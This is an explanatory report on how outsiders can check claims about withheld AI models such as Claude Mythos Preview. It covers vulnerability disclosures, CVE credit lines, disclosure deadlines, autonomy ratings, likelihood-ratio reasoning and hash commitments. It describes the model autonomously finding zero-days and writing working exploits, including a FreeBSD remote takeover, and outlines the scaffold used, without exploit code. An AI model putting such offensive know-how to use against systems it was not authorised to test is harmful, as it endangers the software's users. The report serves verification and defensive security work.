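# Verifying the capabilities of withheld AI models from vulnerability disclosures and other visible effects

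## What is a withheld AI model, and what can outsiders see of it?

A withheld AI model is a trained model that its developer uses or shares with selected parties but does not offer to the public. Developers usually say they withhold a model because it could do serious harm if misused. This claim is hard to check because the people who would normally test it have no access to the model and must rely on the publicly visible effects of its use. For a model that finds security flaws in software, these are mainly flaw reports, patches and software vendors' security notices.

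The main case is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic instead gave access to the members of a new programme for defensive security work, also called Project Glasswing. The members were eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

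On the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a handful of the flaws in technical detail. The team kept the others secret because over 99% of what the model had found still had no patch, and details would have helped attackers. The public therefore had evidence for only a few of the thousands of flaws Anthropic said the model had found. Security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* on Schneier on Security, complained of a "highlight reel" with no figure for how often the model raised false alarms.

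The secrecy was ordinary good practice, but it makes the developer's claims hard to check. A developer that had found thousands of real flaws and one that was exaggerating would both publish very little in the first months.

### The vocabulary of disclosure

Developers can withhold a model to different degrees. In a staged release, a developer gives access first to a few chosen parties and then to wider groups. Project Glasswing was the first step of a staged release.

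A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owners do not want. It is a zero-day if the software's maintainers did not know of it before the finder reported or used it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old zero-day in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash the machine. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to achieve an attacker's goal, and writing one is a separate task from finding the flaw. In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server and also wrote an exploit that gave a stranger on the internet full control of the machine. In FFmpeg, a video library, it found a 16-year-old flaw that Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard to exploit.

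Severity is a rating of a vulnerability's impact, commonly critical, high, medium or low. The FFmpeg flaw was rated below critical because an attacker could write only a few bytes outside the proper memory area. Raters can disagree. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the glossary to its public record of findings, lists separate ratings by the model, an outside reviewer and the maintainer.

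A CVE record is a public entry for one disclosed vulnerability, with a standard identifier such as CVE-2026-4747 for the FreeBSD flaw. An authorised organisation, called the issuer, assigns the identifier. The issuer is often the software's vendor, as Microsoft is for Windows. A GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA) is a notice published through the code-hosting site GitHub, with or without a CVE record. A flaw that Anthropic reported in the publishing software Ghost has both, GHSA-w52v-v783-gw97 and CVE-2026-26980.

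Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and publishing details only after a fix or a set deadline. When an earlier Claude model found a flaw in the Firefox browser, three Anthropic researchers confirmed it in turn. Anthropic then filed the flaw and a proposed patch in the issue tracker of Mozilla, which makes Firefox.

### From candidate finding to advisory

One of Mythos Preview's better-known findings is a vulnerability in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model built an exploit that could let an attacker forge certificates, the digital credentials a browser uses to recognise a website such as a bank's. Such a discovery goes through a long process before a public notice appears, and most findings have not completed it.

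The process starts with a candidate finding, a suspected vulnerability that only the model has checked. Carlini and colleagues describe how researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and give the model a short instruction to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model run in parallel, each on a different file, beginning with the files the model has ranked as most likely to contain bugs. Each copy reads the code, runs the program to test its suspicions, and writes up what it finds with steps to reproduce it. Another copy then reads the write-up and discards bugs that are real but trivial. The process is quick, and the FreeBSD exploit took several hours. Only the organization that ran the search, either Anthropic or a partner, sees the results.

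Anthropic (2026) describes human review as the rate-limiting step on its dashboard of open-source findings. Six outside security firms reproduce each flaw they receive, rate its severity and write the report for the maintainer. This review removes false alarms, but it also delays many real flaws, because Anthropic and the firms cannot report everything they have confirmed. In the Firefox case, the model produced fifty more crashing inputs in the time staff needed to validate and submit the first. In June 2026, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Mythos Preview's backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear at the pace of the first two months. Some maintainers ask for the raw findings, which skip this review and may contain false positives.

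The maintainers learn of the flaw from a private report. Outsiders can follow its progress in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list with one line per finding. Before the report is sent, the line shows a date and a hash, which is a fingerprint of the secret document. Afterwards it also shows the finding's status and severity ratings, but still not the name of the software. A finding may go no further if the maintainers already know of the flaw, or decide not to fix it because the code is hard to reach in practice. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

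Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May says that high- and critical-severity flaws take two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because this figure covers only completed patches and leaves out slow ones still under way. At the time, 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported had patches. By 2 November, of 37,966 candidate flaws from all Claude models, 5,087 had reached maintainers and 629 had patches.

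Maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, either with the patch or later, and some never do. The advisory is the first information about a flaw that everyone can read. The wolfSSL flaw, for example, became CVE-2026-5194.

Someone else may find the same flaw and attack at any point, but releasing a patch adds a particular danger. Anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, while many users have yet to install the fix. Security researchers call a flaw in this state an N-day. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel vulnerabilities. It picked 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those, with no human help after the first prompt. Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, now assumes in its planning that attackers need no time to turn a patch into an exploit. The team calls this a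 reasonable though imperfect model, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

### Anthropic's limit of 90 plus 45 days

In the April post, Anthropic promised to reveal the documents behind its published hashes no later than "90 plus 45 days" after reporting each flaw. The maintainer has 90 days to produce a fix, and users have another 45 days to install it before the full technical details come out.

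If Anthropic reported a flaw on 7 April 2026 and the maintainer needed the whole 90 days, the patch would arrive on 6 July and the full details within another 45 days, by 20 August. If the patch came after two weeks, on 21 April, the details would be due by 5 June. The 90 days start when the flaw is reported, so a candidate flaw that waits half a year for review has no deadline during the wait.

The 90-day limit has also been less strict than it sounds. Garrity pointed out that the policy promised details after 90 days or on release of a patch, whichever came first, but elsewhere set a 45-day wait after the patch. The wording could have been clearer, but the two rules are consistent if the first refers to a basic notice and the second to the full technical account. The policy also allowed a 14-day extension for a maintainer who was making progress, and further adjustments in extenuating circumstances.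 By June, ten findings had passed the 90-day mark without being published. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that were already past the deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

That extra time came with much shorter deadlines. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, with full details generally published 30 days after a patch. Flaws that attackers are already using still have a seven-day target. Flaws reported earlier keep the 90-day deadline. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes the company as saying that the old norms assumed fixes moved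 at human speed and two parties would rarely find the same bug, and that neither assumption still holds.

Other finders follow different disclosure timelines. Project Zero followed a "90 + 30" rule from 2021 until November 2026, when it dropped the extra 30 days. It will cut the remaining 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduced a policy that leaves timelines open-ended by default, so outsiders have no set date by which to expect evidence about an OpenAI model.

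### Why the public record trails the model

In its May update, Anthropic called disclosed vulnerabilities a "lagging indicator" of what models can do, and the dates support this. Full details of a flaw reported on announcement day could properly stay secret until 20 August, but Anthropic launched the next model in the line, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anyone who judged the company by published advisories in the summer of 2026 was therefore seeing a few early results from the previous model.

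Some flaws never leave a public trace, so waiting will not reveal everything to outsiders. A maintainer can fix a flaw in the code without publishing an advisory. Anthropic says that it probably undercounts patches for this reason, and it uses Claude to scan for unannounced ones. Flaws in a company's own online services are even less visible, because the company can repair its servers without asking customers to install anything. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its critical systems with Mythos Preview, and this kind of work doesn't have to produce any CVE records.

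The ledger covers only what Anthropic itself found in open-source software. It excludes partners' findings, which appear to be far more numerous. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, based on a survey of a limited number of partners. Outsiders cannot check that number against a list. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* says that Anthropic at first restricted what partners could share outside the programme, but later relaxed the rule.

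Even when a vulnerability has a public record, the record may not show that the model found it. The credit field in a CVE record is optional, and a maintainer may leave out the finder or name a person without mentioning the tool. Anthropic's dashboard combines Mythos Preview's findings with those of other Claude models. In June, Garrity found that the ledger gave CVE numbers for only 14 of its 27 fixed findings, although all 27 had one. The FreeBSD flaw, the main example in the April announcement, was missing from the ledger but was on the dashboard by November. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger had just received its first update since May.

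Some of the errors favour Anthropic. Garrity also found several entries where the patch seemed to be older than Anthropic's report, so the maintainer or another researcher had probably found the flaw first. The security company AISLE had found one flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. So although a count of CVE records understates what the model found, a raw count of ledger entries can overstate what it added.

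### Who has access now

Access has widened since April. In early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic described the two as the same underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed risky requests, including some on cybersecurity, to a weaker model, and Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos 5.

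Anthropic has kept to this pairing. Version 5.1 followed in September and version 5.2 on 9 November. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Fable again went to everyone and Mythos to verified organisations. Since 6 October, security teams have applied through a Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. The lowest is open to open-source maintainers and to researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities. Glasswing members move into the highest, which has the fewest restrictions. On 30 November, Anthropic extended Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud region for government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

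What Anthropic withholds has therefore changed since April. Anyone can now use the model underneath Mythos 5.2 for programming or research through Fable 5.2. But Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Fable 5.2 blocks most cybersecurity tasks, and cybersecurity is the ability outsiders most want to test. Those without verified access still have to judge that ability largely from publicly disclosed flaws.

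## When does a discovered vulnerability count as evidence of capability?

Anthropic's best-known example from April 2026 is a flaw in FreeBSD, which the company said Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited by itself. A statement like this combines several claims, and only some of them may be true. The flaw could be real but already known, a person could have done the hard part, or a cheaper public model could have done the same. In each case the flaw would still need fixing, but it would be weaker evidence of Mythos Preview's capability.

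The table lists six claims and the evidence that would establish each. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, files, instructions and repeated attempts.

| Claim | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| The flaw is real | The maintainer confirms and fixes it, or an outsider reproduces it |
| It was unknown | Nobody can point to an earlier report, patch or discussion of it |
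| The model found it | A dated record that names the exact model, ideally with a log of the run |
| The model had no substantial human help | The prompts, the scaffold, and an account of who chose the target and who stepped in |
| Available models could not have done it at similar cost | A test that gives public models the same task, tools and budget and counts every attempt |
| The result generalises | Results on targets fixed in advance, with the failures included |

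Maintainers can usually confirm publicly whether a flaw is real and new. Only the model's developer has the logs that show which model found it and how much help the model had. Comparing models or testing whether a result generalises requires an experiment rather than a bug report.

### The FreeBSD flaw

CVE-2026-4747 is a flaw in code that FreeBSD's file server uses to check messages from other machines. The code copied part of an incoming message into a fixed-size area of memory without checking that it would fit. An oversized message could overwrite neighbouring memory and give the sender control of the machine.

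The flaw is real. According to Anthropic's ledger entry, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, the company reported the flaw on 19 March 2026 and FreeBSD acknowledged the report the same day. In *rpcsec_gss*, the FreeBSD developer markj (2026) wrote a fix and noted that an unauthenticated user could run code through the flaw. FreeBSD (2026) published its advisory on 26 March, and an outside company had its own working exploit three days later.

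The flaw endangered fewer machines than the April announcement implied. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who reported the flaw, wrote with colleagues that anyone could take over a machine running NFS, the file-sharing service. FreeBSD said its file server was vulnerable only on machines that had also loaded an extra module for Kerberos, a login system. Carlini had described that module as non-standard in his email to the project.

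Confirmation by the maintainer matters because a finder's own checks can fail. flyingpenguin's *Still No Evidence Mythos Better at Security Than Self-hosted LLMs*, a post on a blog hostile to Anthropic, reports that an organisation with access to Mythos Preview sent five "confirmed" vulnerabilities to the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool. The maintainers accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. The risk of such errors depends on the kind of flaw. Automatic tools can detect memory errors like the FreeBSD one very reliably, and Mozilla confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs that Anthropic sent it from Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they have no equally reliable check for logic bugs, where a program runs normally but does something its designers meant to forbid.

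The flaw also appears to have been unknown. The faulty code entered FreeBSD in November 2008, and the advisory credits no earlier finder. An attacker may have secretly known of it, but it would still have been a zero-day. A nearly identical flaw in another program was public in 2007, which could have made this one easier to find.

### The credit line

It is harder to check which model made the discovery. FreeBSD credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". In March, "Claude" could have meant either Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not yet announced. Anthropic also credits only "Claude" in its own ledger entry.

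The April announcement named Mythos Preview as the model that found the flaw, and Carlini later confirmed this in an email to flyingpenguin. The blog's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) had suspected the older model, but it corrected its account. It also noted that Anthropic staff had been able to use Mythos Preview since 24 February, so the dates are consistent with the attribution. Anthropic had an ordinary reason to keep the credit vague, since a precise one would have revealed an unannounced product. The attribution is therefore believable, but it still relies on Anthropic's word.

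Other credit lines are no more informative. In April, VulnCheck searched the CVE database and found 40 records that credited Anthropic's researchers or outside collaborators. It could tie only CVE-2026-4747 to Project Glasswing, and it had to rely on Anthropic's announcement because the record names no specific model. The record for the critical wolfSSL flaw credits "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic" and doesn't mention AI. One OpenSSL record names two researchers from AISLE and one from Anthropic but doesn't indicate who or what found the flaw first.

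### The claim of full autonomy

Carlini and colleagues wrote that "no human was involved in either the discovery or exploitation" of the flaw after the initial request. They say they used the same scaffold as for OpenBSD and added an instruction to write exploits so they could report the most severe bugs first. The model scanned hundreds of files over several hours and returned a working exploit.

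Carlini's emails, as flyingpenguin relays them, give a fuller account. Carlini wrote the scaffold for finding flaws, built a FreeBSD environment, changed the scaffold's target from Linux to FreeBSD, and started the search. The model found the flaw and ranked it as the most severe. Carlini then gave the model a separate scaffold for writing exploits, and it wrote the exploit without further help.

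The announcement describes one scaffold and one initial request, whereas the emails describe two scaffolds and a person who started the second stage. According to both accounts, nobody helped find the bug or write the exploit, so the discrepancy barely diminishes the model's technical achievement. But "fully autonomously" would mislead readers who take it to mean that the model chose FreeBSD and carried out every later step itself.

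*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, rates autonomy from A0 to A5, a scale modeled on the levels used for self-driving cars. At A3, the system plans and runs the task, but a person prepares each target or steps in when the system gets stuck. At A4, it completes the task on a given target without human intervention. At A5, it also chooses its own targets and works across many of them over long periods. Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the level. The FreeBSD work looks like A4, or perhaps A3 if building the FreeBSD environment counts as preparing the target, but it was not A5.

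Lbath and colleagues also grade the evidence behind each claim. The lowest grade is for a developer's own report, the next for a report with details that others can check, and the highest for independent confirmation. Outsiders have confirmed the FreeBSD flaw, but not the model's autonomy. To confirm the autonomy, they would need the prompts and the log of the run, which Anthropic has not published.

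In one anecdote from the announcement, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. People without security expertise could not have put it in their prompts, although experts may have built it into the scaffold. One autonomous exploit also doesn't show that the model produced the others without help. For some of the browser exploits, the team says it worked with the model to make an automatically generated attack more severe.

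### Could an available model have done it?

The security firm Calif had its own exploit, which it asked Claude to write on 29 March. According to Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* (2026), this took about eight hours, and the model was working for about four of them. Carlini and colleagues mention the result in an aside, where they say that the model was Opus 4.6 and that it needed human guidance, while Mythos Preview did not.

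The prompts, all 44 of which Calif published, support them. In some, the user steered the work by telling the model to proceed in stages, rejecting approaches that would not work from outside the machine, and pointing it to an earlier exploit as a guide for one part. Many of the others only ask questions or request a better write-up. A less patient user might have got nowhere, but this user didn't write the exploit for the model.

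Calif's test also began later in the process. Its first prompt linked to FreeBSD's advisory, which describes the flaw, so Opus 4.6 did not have to find it. The result shows that a public model and a person could exploit this flaw once they knew about it, but not that they could have discovered it. The target was unusually easy because it lacked two defences that would normally hinder such an attack. Exploiting it therefore distinguishes strong models from weaker ones less well than exploiting a harder target would.

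Later evidence narrows the gap on discovery. Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 searched FreeBSD in March and returned 39 confirmed findings, three of which became working remote exploits. AISLE, a competitor with an interest in the answer, counted three FreeBSD flaws found by its own team and three by Carlini over roughly the same period. A public model could therefore find serious flaws in FreeBSD at the time. These cases don't show whether it would have found CVE-2026-4747 at a similar cost. Testing that would take a controlled replication with public models, because nobody gave both models the same starting point, tools and budget.

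### How the examples were chosen

Even if Mythos Preview did everything Anthropic claims it did in FreeBSD, it might do worse on other software. Anthropic chose the examples, and its choices could make the model seem more or less capable than it is.

Carlini and colleagues say the exploits they could discuss were the simplest ones, which would mean the public examples understate the model's capabilities. But they also picked flaws they found particularly interesting, and of the more than 20 exploits the model wrote for known Linux flaws, they described the two they thought showed it at its best. This selection could make the public examples overstate what the model can usually do. Outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

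The Schneier on Security essay that criticized the missing false-alarm rate also points out that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as widely used open-source projects. FreeBSD is one of these projects, but the code in a medical device or an industrial control system is not, so success on one kind of software is weak evidence of success on the other.

The FreeBSD exploit doesn't show that Mythos Preview could take over an arbitrary server from the internet, because it worked where the usual defences were absent. The announcement reports that similar attempts failed against Linux, where those defences were present. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not turn any of them into a working remote exploit. It did succeed with attacks that start from an ordinary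 user account on the machine. In a program for running virtual machines, it found a flaw but failed to exploit it.

### The missing denominator

A success is also hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts it took. Anthropic reported that its search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, at a total cost of just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since they could not have known beforehand which run would succeed.

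Someone who wanted to repeat the discovery would need to budget for the whole search, which cost up to 400 times as much as the successful run. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so $20,000 overstates the cost of finding this one flaw. The right figure depends on how many of the other findings were real and how serious they were, but the announcement does not include that information.

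The number of runs also matters for comparing models, because a weaker model can match a stronger one's chance of finding a flaw if it is run more times. Suppose, hypothetically, that each run of a strong model costs $20 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a certain flaw, while each run of a weaker model costs $4 and has a 1 in 5,000 chance. For $20,000, a developer could run the strong model 1,000 times or the weaker one 5,000 times, and either search would have about a 63% chance of finding the flaw at least once. The public would see the same advisory whichever model found it.

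For the FreeBSD flaw, Anthropic gave no cost or number of runs, only "several hours" and "hundreds of files". It also didn't say how many other projects it had searched without finding anything worth describing. A full denominator would include those projects, as well as the failed runs on projects where it did find something.

Lbath and colleagues account for this concern in their ratings. Under their approach, a report that covers hundreds of results and gives its denominator can establish a level of capability by itself, while a small sample needs support from other evidence. They give Mythos Preview a high rating for accuracy partly because independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed. That denominator counts findings rather than runs, so the percentage shows how often a reported flaw was real but not how much searching each one took.

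### How far should one finding change our minds?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it. The probabilities in the following examples are invented to show the method.

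Suppose an outsider thinks a withheld model is as likely as not to be better than public models, and the developer then announces a valid zero-day. If the model is better, the probability of such an announcement is, say, 0.95. If it is not, the probability might still be 0.8, because a developer with an ordinary model, a good scaffold and a large budget would probably find a zero-day too. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.19. This moves the odds that the model is better from 1:1 to about 1.19:1, which raises the outsider's probability from 50% to only about 54%.

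The figure of 0.8 is invented, but a fairly high one is reasonable because AI systems were already finding zero-days before Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues date discovery without human intervention to mid-2025, when companies judged 72% of 886 reports from the agent XBOW to be genuine. Carlini and colleagues say Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked.

Suppose that an independent tester gives the withheld model and the best public models the same new targets, tools and budget, and the withheld model outperforms the others by a large margin set in advance. Even a superior model might miss this margin, so we give it a probability of only 0.5 of passing, and we give a model that is not superior a probability of 0.01. A pass is then 50 times as likely if the model is superior, which raises our belief that it is superior from 50% to 98%. A superior model is less likely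 to pass this test than to produce a zero-day, but passing is much stronger evidence because an ordinary model would almost never do it.

Even a small doubt about whether the test was fair makes its result much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the set-up favours the withheld model so heavily that it would produce the same report whether or not the model is superior. The probability of the result is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 if the model is superior, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 if it is not. The likelihood ratio falls from 50 to about 5, and belief that the model is superior reaches only about 83%.

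Ten independent zero-day finds, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would raise belief that the model has the capability from 50% to about 85%. Ten finds from the same search are weaker evidence, because one large budget or one good scaffold could explain them all.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to the controlled test was an experiment on Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. This is much better evidence of superiority than any single zero-day, because equal models would be very unlikely to differ so much. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and left out the sandbox that normally contains an attack on the browser. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* adds, citing Anthropic's technical documentation, that Mythos Preview started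 from crashes Opus 4.6 had already found. The blog also says that the success rate drops to 4.4% without the two most productive bugs. These points limit what we can infer from the result about attacks on a fully protected browser, but they don't explain why Mythos Preview did so much better than Opus 4.6.

### Must a zero-day discovery be genuine?

Carlini and colleagues prefer zero-days to ordinary benchmarks because a model tested on old vulnerabilities may remember the answers. When they asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to guides others had published. They argue that a previously unknown flaw cannot have been in the training data, so "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine".

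If nobody had written about a flaw anywhere before a model found it, the model can't have recalled that particular flaw, but a human may still have steered the model to it. A researcher who already suspects one function can tell the model to look there, and the flaw will be just as new as if the model had searched the whole system.

The model may also have learned about a similar flaw from its training data. Zero Day Initiative's *Multiple Kerberos Implementations Authentication Context Stack Overflow Vulnerability* (2007) describes the same mistake in MIT's version of Kerberos, in a function with almost the same name. The advisory quotes the faulty line of code, which was also in FreeBSD until March 2026. According to the blog flyingpenguin, both programs took the code from the same source, and FreeBSD imported it in 2008 without the correction MIT had made the year before. The blog concludes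 that the discovery "was actually just retrieval".

That conclusion goes too far. The blog offers no evidence that the model drew on the 2007 MIT flaw, and spotting an old mistake in a new place is a normal part of security research. Nobody had reported this one in 17 years, although a text search for the published line would have found it. Still, recognising a known mistake is easier than discovering a new kind, and "zero-day" covers both. A log of the run might show whether the model drew on the MIT flaw. Tests on flaws with no similar published examples would show how much it depends on such precedents.

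Heavy search can find zero-days without any understanding of the code. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes, have found unknown flaws in operating systems for more than a decade. A zero-day is therefore stronger evidence of capability when fuzzing has already failed to find it. People had run fuzzers on FFmpeg for years without finding the 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview reported. Although that flaw is much less dangerous than the FreeBSD one, it may be better evidence of the model's skill at finding bugs.

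## How can a developer prove it holds a finding without revealing it?

In April 2026, Anthropic published hash commitments for a few of the Mythos Preview findings that it could not yet describe. A hash commitment is a short fingerprint of a secret document. Once the owner reveals the document, anyone can check it against the fingerprint and confirm that the owner already had it when the fingerprint appeared. Researchers have also built zero-knowledge proofs of vulnerability, which can show that a secret exploit works, but so far only for fairly small programs.

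### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a document of any length into a fixed-length number, called a hash, which is always the same for the same document. A developer writes up a flaw, computes the hash of the file and publishes only the hash. After the maintainer has released a patch, the developer publishes the file. Anyone can then compute the file's hash and compare it with the published one. Changing a single comma in the file would give a completely different hash.

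A toy hash function shows how this works. It numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, multiplies each letter's number by its position in the word, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. If a developer finds a flaw in a program's file handling and its secret document is the single word FILE, the hash is 6 × 1 + 9 × 2 + 12 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 80. The developer publishes "80" in April and the word in August, and anyone can then repeat the calculation. If the developer tried to pass off DISK as its April document, the sum would be 123, giving a hash of 23 instead of 80.

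This toy hash is too weak for real use. An outsider with a list of the program's parts could hash every name on it and see that FILE is one of the few that give 80. The developer could also cheat. PORT adds up to 180, which also ends in 80, so a developer who noticed this beforehand could publish "80" and later reveal whichever word turned out to name a real flaw. Cryptographers call a commitment "hiding" if outsiders cannot work out the document from the hash, and "binding" if the committer cannot later switch to a different document.

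### Why binding needs collision resistance

Anthropic used SHA-3-224, a standard function that produces 224-bit (56-character) hashes, for its April commitments. Carlini and colleagues say they rely on its pre-image resistance, which means that nobody with only a hash can feasibly find a document that produces it. They add that "for similar reasons" they could not reveal a different document later.

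Pre-image resistance helps keep the document secret, but it is not enough to bind a dishonest developer to that document. Before publishing a hash, the developer can look for any two suitable documents that share one, without having to match an existing hash. Collision resistance prevents the developer from finding such a pair.

Collisions are much easier to find than pre-images. With the toy hash, finding a word that gives 80 would take about 100 random words on average. But 13 random words are more likely than not to include two with the same hash, because 13 words form 78 pairs. To cheat with a real hash function, a developer could write one report about a flaw in a web browser and another about a flaw in an operating system, then vary the spacing and wording of both until a version of one had the same hash as a version of the other.

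Anthropic's explanation leaves out collision resistance, the property that matters most for binding, but its commitments are still binding in practice. Finding a collision for an ideal 224-bit hash takes about 2¹¹² attempts, compared with 2²²⁴ for a pre-image. Even 2¹¹² attempts would take about 160 million years at a billion billion per second. SHA-3's designers intended it to resist collisions as well as pre-image attacks, and nobody has published a collision for the full function.

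Hiding requires more than pre-image resistance. If a document is short or predictable, outsiders can guess it and check each guess against the hash, as with FILE. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the document before hashing it. Without this precaution, a detailed technical report is still much safer than a single word, because anyone who could guess the report word for word would already know the flaw.

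### The 15 hashes of April 2026

The April post contains 15 hashes, seven for written reports and eight for proof-of-concept exploits. Some findings have both, so the 15 files seem to cover 12 findings. These include two browser exploits, three ways for an ordinary user to take over an operating system, three flaws in cryptography libraries and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. Even if Anthropic released all 15 files and every one was sound, they would support only about a dozen of the thousands of findings it claimed.

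Carlini and colleagues warn in a footnote that a commitment proves nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty". An outsider can rule out completely empty files, because the SHA-3-224 hash of an empty file begins with 6b4e0342 and none of the 15 hashes does. But the hash of a file containing unrelated text would look just as convincing as the hash of one containing a browser exploit.

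Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to its document within the 90-plus-45-day limit. For a flaw reported on 7 April, that limit ended on 20 August. Some deadlines may be later, because Anthropic gave no reporting dates in the post and wrote that it was still "in various stages of reporting" its further FreeBSD findings.

The deadline is clearer for one of the cryptography reports. It concerns a critical flaw that became public on the morning of the announcement, so Anthropic should have published the report by 20 August at the latest. A text-only copy of the post from 17 July still shows the hashes for this report and the other 14, but it would not show any links Anthropic had added under them.

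By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard listed three flaws that resemble findings in the April post. One lets an attacker bypass certificate checks in Botan, a cryptography library. Another is in Firecracker, a program for running virtual machines, and lets a guest machine write outside its permitted memory on the host. The third lets an ordinary FreeBSD user gain control of the machine. These could be the flaws behind three of the commitments, but confirming a match would require byte-for-byte copies of the original April files.

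Neither the July copy nor the November dashboard shows that Anthropic has opened any of the 15 commitments. Publishing a flaw on the dashboard does not open the April commitment to it, because the dashboard's hashes come from different documents and a different version of SHA-3. If Anthropic has patched and published some of these findings, it could open those commitments at little risk by posting the old files.

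### What the ledger commits to

Anthropic launched its disclosure ledger with the dashboard on 22 May 2026. The ledger uses SHA-3-512, whose hashes are more than twice as long. Each hash covers a standard form instead of whatever file the researchers had. Anthropic's glossary lists the form's fields, including the project, the exact version of the code, the location and type of the bug, the time of discovery, a technical description and the steps to reproduce the flaw. The form also records the severity ratings given by Claude and the outside security firm at the time of hashing.

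The company writes the form in JSON, a common text format for labelled data, with the labels sorted and no spaces between the parts, so the same information always produces the same file and the same hash. The form contains a hash of the exploit instead of the exploit itself, so Anthropic can later publish the form without publishing a working attack, and it still cannot substitute a different exploit.

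A fixed form makes it harder for a developer to commit to something vague and interpret it later. Commitments can still lack detail, because Anthropic records a field as null if it did not know the information or chose not to commit to it.

When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic names the software and publishes a page for the finding, with the sealed form attached. An outsider can download the form, compute its SHA-3-512 hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. The outsider should also compare the description with the maintainer's patch and look for a copy of the hash made before the flaw became public.

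The FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747 shows why the earlier copy matters. FreeBSD published its advisory nearly two months before the ledger existed. A matching hash for this entry would show that the form had not changed since Anthropic listed it, but not that Anthropic knew of the flaw before the public did. FreeBSD's dated advisory, which credits Carlini and Claude, is much better evidence of that.

Anthropic says it never removes a hash from the ledger, which stops it from quietly deleting its failures. It marks some entries as withdrawn, which can mean that it retracted the finding, the flaw was already known, or someone edited the form. An edit gives the finding a new hash and a new entry. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, outsiders see only the hash and its date, so they can't tell a false alarm from a corrected typing error. Anthropic also marks an entry as a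 duplicate if it later learns that two of its findings are the same bug.

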